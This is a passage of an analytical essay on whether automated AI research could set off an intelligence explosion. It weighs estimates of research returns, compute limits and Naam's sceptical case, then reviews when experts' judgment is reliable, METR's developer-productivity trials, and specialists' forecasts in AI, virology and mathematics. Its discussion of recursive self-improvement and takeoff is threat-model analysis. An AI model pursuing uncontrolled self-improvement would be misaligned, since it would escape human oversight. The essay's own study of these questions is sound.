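A larger difficulty is that compute grew quickly throughout the period behind the estimates. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress that looks like the work of more researchers may have come from more chips. For illustration, if the two grew at the same rate and labour deserves 55% of the credit, the average apparent *r* of 1.39 in their calculation would be about 0.76 on a fixed stock of chips. That is below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion, so progress would slow down.

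Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. A thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has, so a gain in ability may be worth more than the equations imply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from the evidence available then that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That is still a reasonable reading of the central estimates, but the intervals around them are too wide to justify much confidence in it.

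The equations also leave out how long each round of the loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stayed at three months, a lab would get four rounds a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a bigger gain than the one before. Large training runs can take three months or more. Labs can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much shorter that will make it.

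### Are there enough chips?

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could do expert research at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the number of tokens (word-like units of text) that its chips can generate in a day by the number that a model generates on a day-long research task. With that many researchers, a lab would be acutely short of compute for their experiments, particularly since a chip that is running a researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

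How bad that shortage would be depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli borrows an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed compute, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour about 12.6 times as fast. Fixed compute reduces the gains from extra labour in this equation but never caps them. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, a project that spends 10% of its time waiting can never become more than ten times as fast. The truth probably lies between the two, because a clever researcher can learn more from each experiment but still has to run some.

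The dispute also depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Suppose a convincing test of a new method has to use 1% as much compute as the largest training run. When that run grows tenfold, each test needs ten times as much compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many tests. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments have to grow this way, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible. More efficient training wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since it would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the largest run by the same proportion.

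If small experiments are enough, this obstacle mostly disappears. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better AI might extend the method. But some improvements hardly show up in small models. The transformer's advantage is much larger at large scale than at small scale, so a lab that tested it only on tiny models might have underestimated it. TasteVal suggests that AI can use an experimental budget better than people can, but it doesn't show how large that budget needs to be for a frontier model.

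Even a firm limit on chips might only delay an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if software feedback is too weak on its own, AI could still speed up chip design and production. But factories take years to build, so a feedback loop that depends on them would start much more slowly.

### Naam's case, and what has happened to it

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that on current data the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, improvements in AI speed up research by less and less, keeping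 up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

METR's assessment has weakened the last point since Naam wrote in September. The public evidence was ambiguous, and Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

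A new training method can also speed up progress, without any feedback loop from AI doing research. The research group Epoch AI had already found that progress on three of four measures accelerated at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The introduction of these models doesn't explain METR's result very well, since METR's earlier period already included the first of them, but a later change in training method could have had a similar effect.

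The point about short tasks is still true but may not stay true. Agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, though it can double only once more. The next important question is whether agents do as well on tasks that take days or weeks, and on tasks that can't be scored automatically.

Diminishing returns are the most durable part of Naam's case, but they don't settle the question by themselves. Believers accept them too. β measures them, and *r* can be above 1 even when every idea is harder to find than the last. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated while each further unit of it has cost more. We would expect this if companies were making progress by buying more chips, which fits Tadepalli's account of Anthropic well.

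The claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak also contradicts Chan and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They agree that the gains from automation are still too small for an explosion. They expect AI to take over much more of the work, and their estimates of *r* apply only once it has taken over all of it. Naam describes the present loop better, while the argument about a fully automated loop rests on three estimates with wide intervals and some economics borrowed from elsewhere.

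The boldest reply comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues in the essay Smith quotes that AI research resembles mathematics. In both, he says, a model can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and in mathematics AI went from failing at sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem within a few years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030.

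The comparison with mathematics works well for writing code that runs faster, since researchers can time the code in seconds, but less well for a new way of training frontier models. Checking a proof takes little computation, whereas testing whether a training method works at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's chips. If small tests reliably predict the results of large runs, AI research will become much more like mathematics, and Patel's argument will be hard to reject.

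### What each side should hope to see

The most informative test would be for a lab to keep its experimental compute flat while its AI researchers improved. If its models kept improving at an accelerating rate, compute would not be the tight limit that sceptics expect. If progress sped up only when the lab bought more chips, Tadepalli and Naam would have the stronger case. A company could run a smaller version by giving similar teams the same AI tools and different compute budgets.

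Outsiders can track the pace of progress. Another year at about twice the old rate would fit either view, since Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain that pace. A rise to three or four times the old rate, without a matching increase in compute, would be evidence for an explosion. A fall back towards 1.4 times the old rate would suggest that Anthropic had made a burst of easy gains.

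Testing research taste would mean recording the research directions that models and experienced lab staff recommend, funding some of each, and comparing the results a year later. It would weaken the sceptics' case if the models' long-term recommendations turned out as well as the staff's, and the believers' case if models kept beating people at short, scored tasks while people still made every choice that matters over a year.

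Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, because nobody can estimate *r* properly without those figures. Anthropic let METR see some of the relevant evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and then redacted it.

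## When does hands-on experience make someone a reliable judge?

Most people cannot estimate the returns to research effort themselves, so they have to decide whose judgment to trust. Engineers offer their years of watching software break as a reason to trust theirs, and lab researchers offer their years of watching models improve. Psychologists have studied for decades when experience makes people good judges, and they have found that it depends heavily on the task. People are also bad at noticing when they have moved from a task they have mastered to one they haven't.

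### Livestock judges and stockbrokers

Around 1990, psychologists disagreed about experts. Those who studied decision-making kept finding biased and mistaken judgments, often among professionals such as clinical psychologists. Those who studied how experts think, in subjects such as physics, found that experts outperformed novices in almost every way. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that both groups were right about the people they had studied. Competence requires knowledge, certain character traits, mental skill and good decision-making strategies, but it also requires a suitable task, a factor researchers had mostly neglected.

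Shanteau's review found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reproduces both lists and explains that in the successful occupations, outcomes are fairly predictable and people get plenty of practice and good feedback. It also helps to judge something that stays the same while it is examined, such as a soil sample, rather than something that keeps changing, such as a stock market.

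Nurses, physicians and auditors judge some things well and others poorly. An auditor can be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think nearly all professionals have it. An engineer who is superb at tracking down memory leaks, or a researcher who is superb at training models, may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will do in 2030.

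### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an experienced person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs an adequate chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while Klein had studied how well it serves firefighters and nurses. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and subtitled their paper "A Failure to Disagree". Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, gives much the same requirements.

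One example on Klein's side of the argument is nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had noticed, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein think the nurses could do this because the signs were real and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to recognise them.

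A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over a long evening. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. In the early twentieth century, one physician repeatedly guessed correctly which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his guesses by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

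Confidence does not show that someone has this kind of skill either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's records showed that the assessments were practically worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore how certain an expert feels and ask what the expert has had the chance to learn.

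Debugging meets their conditions about as well as any job does. A programmer changes a line, runs the tests and often knows within minutes whether the change worked. At ten attempts a day, ten years of work provides more than 20,000 of these small lessons. Takeoff has never happened, so neither engineers nor researchers have had any practice at predicting one. Here is a rough comparison of four judgments that people ask engineers to make:

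| Judgment | When the answer arrives | Previous chances to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Does this change fix the bug? | Within minutes | Thousands |
| How long will this task take me? | Within hours or days | Hundreds |
| Did AI save me time on it? | Never, outside an experiment | Almost none |
| Will automated AI research set off a takeoff? | Years later, if at all | None |

The conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reach conclusions by explicit reasoning. An astronomer can predict an eclipse more than a century away because the theory behind the prediction has passed so many tests. Similarly, someone can derive a fast takeoff from equations for research effort and diminishing returns without having lived through one, though those equations haven't passed comparable tests. When a forecast rests on explicit reasoning, its credibility depends on the argument, and the forecaster's years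 in the field add little.

### Tetlock keeps score

Philip Tetlock tested experts on questions where feedback is slow and the environment may not be regular at all. He recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made some 28,000 predictions over many years on topics such as elections, inflation and wars. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

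Experts do know something. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But neither years of experience nor forecasting within one's own speciality made any difference to accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge improves political forecasts up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds very little after that.

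The experts' accuracy did depend on their style of thinking. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied a favourite theory to everything and often declared outcomes certain or impossible. Those he called foxes drew on many sources and often said "however". The foxes did modestly better than random guessing, and the hedgehogs did worse.

"Better machines will build better machines" is one big idea about takeoff, and "software projects always hit the same hard problems" is another. Either may be true, but Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of anyone who draws a confident date, or a confident "never", from a single idea.

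The success of predicting "more of the same" doesn't settle the dispute, because people disagree about which trend to extend. Someone who expects a takeoff can extend the rapid growth in METR's time horizons, while a sceptic can extend the much longer history in which no invention has set off explosive growth of any kind.

Tetlock scored experts' forecasts because experts rarely admit that they were wrong. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), the opening chapter of his book on the study, describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq reacted when nobody found the weapons of mass destruction they had expected. Some said the weapons would turn up. Others said they had gone to Syria, or that overestimating the danger had been the right mistake to make. People in the takeoff debate can avoid admitting error in similar ways. Believers can repeatedly postpone the date by a few years,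 and sceptics can decide that whatever AI has just learned to do was never the hard part. This is much harder to do when a forecast has a date and an agreed measure.

Weather forecasters show how far good feedback can take people, and where it stops helping. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied, which means that when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Yet their accuracy drops after three or four days, and beyond a week a coin toss would do as well. The same people, with the same training, are excellent about tomorrow and useless about next month. (During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. The reply was that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".)

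### How can an outsider choose between experts?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what someone who knows little about a subject should do when two experts contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

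Outsiders usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them. Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, but considers it risky to rely on, since a practised debater can look well informed. It rarely helps outsiders choose between the two sides on takeoff, because each side has a reply to most of the other's points and both lack evidence on the same questions, such as how well small experiments predict what will work in the largest models.

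Counting heads is more treacherous than it looks. Suppose experts X and Y both believe some claim *H*. In Goldman's analysis, an outsider who learns this should multiply the odds of *H* by:

P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false) × P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)

The first ratio measures how strong the evidence from X's opinion is, and the second measures how much Y's opinion adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when *H* is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same in both cases.

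Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they formed their opinions independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert has an 80% chance of believing a takeoff is coming if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Each independent expert who believes it then doubles the odds. A listener who started at 20% would rise to 33% after hearing one such expert, and to 89% after hearing five who had each examined the evidence separately. If the other four had picked up their opinion from the first, the listener should stay at 33%. Colleagues at a lab who read the same internal results and talk to each other fall somewhere in between, as do engineers who have all read the same essay on why typing was never the bottleneck.

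Credentials are weaker evidence of good judgment about AI takeoff than they seem. A professorship, a prize or a job at a frontier lab shows that other specialists think highly of someone's research or engineering, but those specialists weren't assessing forecasts of takeoff.

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect findings. The study found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. That doesn't show that anyone lied. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because an outsider who consults more experts will meet the same bias again. Engineers, like lab researchers and academics, have an interest in the answer, because AI that could do all their work would make their skills much less valuable. It isn't obvious whether this makes them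 play down the danger or exaggerate it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Checking them seems to require the expertise that an outsider lacks, but he argues that difficult claims often become easy to check with time. Only a specialist can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A person who is repeatedly right about such claims must know something, even if nobody else can follow the method.

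No AI takeoff has happened yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. Some people have records on shorter-term questions, such as how models would score on a given test by a given year. Those records are useful, but forecasting skill doesn't always carry over to harder questions. Weather forecasters' skill at predicting this week, for example, doesn't carry over to next month. Relying on these records for takeoff assumes that skill at predicting next year's models carries over to an event unlike anything in the record.

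### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

People who use AI tools every day should at least know how much the tools help them. METR tested this in early 2025, in an experiment meant mainly to measure how much the tools helped. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code each.

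The developers listed real jobs that their projects needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool but mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

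Listing the tasks in advance avoided a problem in earlier studies, which measured output by lines of code or number of changes. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one job into three changes.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. (The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.) They had also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result. This is what everyone's answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

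| | Minutes with AI | Too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 | 43 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | 39 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | 57 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 | 58 |
| Measured result | 119 | |

Every group got the direction wrong. The developers were the closest, but after finishing the tasks they still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, a change of four percentage points from their earlier estimate.

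The machine-learning experts came from frontier labs and leading universities. They knew far more than the economists about how the models work, but their average forecast was almost the same as the economists'. They also had detailed information about the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and Becker and colleagues offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

Ranking the groups on this basis would be a mistake. They were all predicting the same single result, so one surprise made all their forecasts inaccurate. The developers were also forecasting their own work, task by task, which is easier than forecasting a stranger's. And a more cautious forecast isn't necessarily better informed, since the economists would have come closest if AI had halved the time.

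### Why didn't they notice?

The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times, so their expertise was fractionated even within the same tasks.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions offer a good explanation. Developers see how long each task takes, so over the years they learn to estimate task times. But they do each task only once, with or without AI, so they never find out how long it would have taken the other way. Even in the trial, each developer did only eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without. If task times typically differ from their average by half, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of about a quarter between the averages of two groups that small, so a developer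 would not notice a 19% slowdown.

The METR developers may also have judged effort instead of time. Kahneman and Klein say that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without realising it. For example, people asked to guess the final college grades of a student who could read fluently at four tend to pick grades about as impressive as the early reading. Some of the METR developers said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Time spent that way could easily feel shorter. This is a guess, though, since Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers had traded speed for ease.

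Kahneman and Klein thought engineers were usually good at recognising the limits of their competence. Mistakes in their work have quick and obvious consequences, so they learn to pass questions to someone better qualified. That habit doesn't seem to have helped programmers judge their own speed, perhaps because they don't see it as a question for someone else.

The developers' skill also helps explain why AI slowed them down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Much of what they knew about their projects had never been written down, so the AI couldn't use it. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 20 possible causes they examined, including this unwritten knowledge and the developers' overoptimism about AI. They call the analysis speculative, because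 16 people are too few to separate the causes properly.

Sixteen people are also too few to represent programmers. The interval only just excludes zero, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. Most importantly, the tools date from the first half of 2025, when the best models had time horizons of around an hour or two, so it is a mistake to quote the 19% as a fact about coding agents in late 2026.

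### The developers who wouldn't switch it off

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called the results an unreliable signal, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

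Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

This can make a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI would halve the time for half of them and make no difference to the rest. If she submits every task, the trial will show a saving of 25%. If she holds back the ones AI would speed up, because she can't face doing them by hand, it will show no saving.

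METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long the agent's task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably saved more time than its figures suggest and that it was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

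TFD (2026), an outside analyst, reanalysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and calculated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%. To see how much selection could matter, TFD also chose assumptions that favoured a high figure. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving would be around 20%.

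The gap between 12% and 5% is only weak evidence that these developers had some idea of where AI helped, because TFD picked the one-hour cut-off after trying others and finding that it widened the gap.

The refusal itself is weak evidence that AI was saving a lot of time, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping, and people may use a tool because they enjoy the work more with it. But one developer in the second trial admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. People can easily mistake a 19% loss for a 20% gain, but they are much less likely to be wrong about the direction of a tenfold difference, even if the 20 hours is itself a guess.

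METR has proposed several ways to address the problem, including shorter experiments, better pay and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI use by developer instead of by task. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would give anyone who hates working without AI even more reason not to take part.

### From one task to a takeoff

Engineers' and researchers' impressions of how AI affects their productivity deserve suspicion. An engineer who says that agents have doubled her output, or that they are a waste of time, can't repeat the month without them to compare. Lab researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate their own speed-up, because they don't do the same research twice.

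The developers in the first trial overrated AI, so the trial doesn't support the idea that practitioners doubt AI because they fail to see how useful it is. Sceptics of takeoff sometimes cite the trial, but it doesn't support practitioners' doubts about takeoff either. Someone who overrated a code editor in the spring of 2025 could still be right or wrong about what automated research will do in 2030.

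Both trials also measured people working with AI, whereas takeoff depends on AI working without them, and results for one may not carry over to the other. Participants in the first trial spent much of the extra time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of such tasks right on their own, though the agents left out documentation and tests and broke the projects' style rules. An AI tool that slows down the expert supervising it may therefore need only a few improvements before it can work unsupervised.

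A better trial would show how much today's agents help today's programmers, but not whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, because nobody in the trial would be building a better AI. Lab researchers could get closer by writing down, before each experiment, whether they expect it to work. After a few hundred predictions, they and their employer would know whether their judgment was any good. Forecasting takeoff would still require judging how thousands of such experiments add up once AI chooses them all, which nobody has had the chance to practise.

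## Do specialists forecast AI well in their own field?

Nobody has practised forecasting a takeoff, but specialists have often predicted what AI would do in their own fields, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Specialists can draw on their knowledge of the task, which includes what the work involves, where it goes wrong and what counts as doing it properly. They can also draw on knowledge of the trend, meaning how fast AI has been improving at similar work. A virologist usually knows the task far better than the trend, while AI researchers forecasting their own job should know both.

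### AI researchers on their own job

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expected their own occupation to be automated last of the four that the surveys named, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. In Grace and colleagues' list of the 2023 forecasts, the 50% date for AI researchers comes after those for surgeons, HLMI (2047) and an AI solution to a famous open problem in mathematics (2050), and only the automation of every job comes later.

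The comparison with HLMI means little, because asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by decades. But the question was worded the same way for all four occupations, so the wording can't explain why AI researchers expected their own job to be automated later than surgeons' jobs. When respondents suggested a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most answers (91) fell under "computer and mathematical" work, ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56).

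Researchers may know about difficulties that outsiders can't see, such as how often experiments fail for reasons that nobody writes down. Or they may overrate how hard their work is, as people tend to do with skills that took them years to learn. A survey could test this by asking surgeons the same questions, but nobody seems to have tried it. If surgeons and AI researchers each expected their own job to be automated last, at least one group would have to be wrong.

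Both explanations could be true. A researcher knows the difficulties of research much better than those of surgery. She could be right about when her own job will be automated and still get the order of the two jobs wrong, because she sets too early a date for surgeons.

The survey offers some evidence of hidden difficulty. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 AI could run a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. That is at least eight years before their 50% date for AI that can do a researcher's whole job, although papers are the job's main product. The gap may reflect the other work researchers do, such as deciding which questions deserve a paper.

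Other answers suggest that respondents had given too little weight to the trend. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for an automated AI researcher shrank by about 22 years (confidence interval 9 to 35) among people who answered in years. The wait for automated surgeons shrank by six years, and the wait for automated truck drivers didn't change. An AI researcher's job was much the same in both years, so the new date must mostly reflect what respondents had learned about AI. But distant dates have more room to shift, and the expected date for automating all occupations moved even further.

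Grace and colleagues also estimated the trend without asking for a forecast. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the gap to human-level performance had closed in that time. If a fifth of the gap had closed in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median answer implied another 19 years, or 2042. That date is probably too late, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first. These answers concern AI's performance in areas such as speech recognition, not the researcher's job. Still, respondents did not expect AI to be able to do their own job until after 2050, despite the fast progress they reported in their areas.

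AI specialists were already cautious before these surveys. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found that, compared with non-experts, experts in AI and robotics considered fewer occupations at risk and expected human-level AI decades later.

By November 2026, AI was already doing much of the job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale for AI's part in AI research, from no involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Anthropic estimates that over 90% of its work is at level 3, "AI collaborates", or higher. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The report concludes that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of research over to AI entirely. A 50% date after 2050 now looks much too late for that part of the job. However, people still choose most of the research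 directions, which many researchers had said would be the hardest part to automate.

Forecasters who work mainly from trends now give a date more than 20 years earlier than the survey's. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Before November, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They revised their forecasts largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so knowing the trend doesn't guarantee a stable forecast either.

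Knowing a job well doesn't always make people cautious about predicting that AI will take it over. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff expect AI to take over far more of their own work than other American workers do. Both groups know their own work, so that knowledge can't explain the difference.

### Virologists and two kinds of test

Some forecasts about AI in biology can already be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts predicted that a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting around 2030 or later, but models had done so by early 2025. The top forecasters also predicted it much too late, so general skill at forecasting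 didn't prevent the error.

The institute had also asked how such abilities would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached thresholds like this one. By the experts' own estimates, the higher risk they had expected in the 2030s already applied.

Virologists knew how hard such questions were for other virologists, but not for AI models. On one test of this kind, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test. A question that requires years of lab experience and knowledge of an obscure paper is very hard for a person, but it may be much easier for a model trained on most of the literature.

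A later study found the opposite mistake. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks:

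| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Almost everyone expected AI to help more than it did, and the virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results. But the virologists' main mistake was about novices. They expected 30% to succeed without any AI, more than four times the actual share. The improvement they expected from AI, from 30% to 40%, was about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. (Subtracting or dividing medians is rough, because the median person may differ from one column to the next.)

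So the virologists may have underrated the difficulty of their own work, whereas AI researchers are accused of overrating the difficulty of theirs. Someone who has kept cells alive for 20 years can easily forget how many mistakes a beginner could make that would kill them.

The trial doesn't establish much about AI, because so few people succeeded. With the novices split about evenly, the percentages correspond to five successes in one group and four in the other, so AI could have helped moderately without the trial detecting it. The ranking of the forecasters is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues found the same order in more than three-quarters of their resampled data, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

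The two biology studies are consistent if a written test and laboratory work require different skills. Models improved on the test much faster than specialists expected, but novices using the same generation of models still couldn't do the laboratory work. Before they learned the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although models had by then passed the test that experts had associated with a much higher risk. Their panel and their definition of an outbreak differed from the earlier study's, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. But the forecasters may well have decided that passing the test meant less than experts had assumed.

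After seeing the result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They therefore expected four years of better models to raise the success rate by only four percentage points. These forecasts could be too low for the same reason as the virology dates.

### Mathematics before and after 2026

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers gave this an even chance of happening within 27 years. The equivalent forecast for AI routinely proving theorems that leading journals would publish was 22 years. Among people who answered in years, the theorem forecast barely changed after ChatGPT's release.

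OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. People can argue about whether the agents had as little human help as the survey question required, but the solution came after three years, far sooner than the 27 the survey forecast. The survey did leave some chance of an early result, about 7% within three years if the chance was the same every year and reached 50% after 27.

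These respondents were AI researchers, so ignorance of AI can't explain the error. Understanding how the methods work evidently isn't enough to predict how fast they will improve at a particular task. Few of the respondents were mathematicians, who could have said which parts of a proof a computer can check, and this may have contributed to the error.

Mathematicians don't seem to have done much better, though the evidence is thin. In November 2024 the Fields medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians, and thought AI would not be able to solve them for "several years at least". Less than two years later the best models had reached 94%, by Benjamin Todd's count. The problems can take a specialist days, and Tao was surely right about how hard they were for people.

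There seems to be no systematic record of what mathematicians expected before 2026. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) asked mathematicians in October what they thought of AI in mathematics and how their position in the profession affected their view, but Hagen says it isn't meant to be rigorous. People who already know what happened also tend to remember having expected it.

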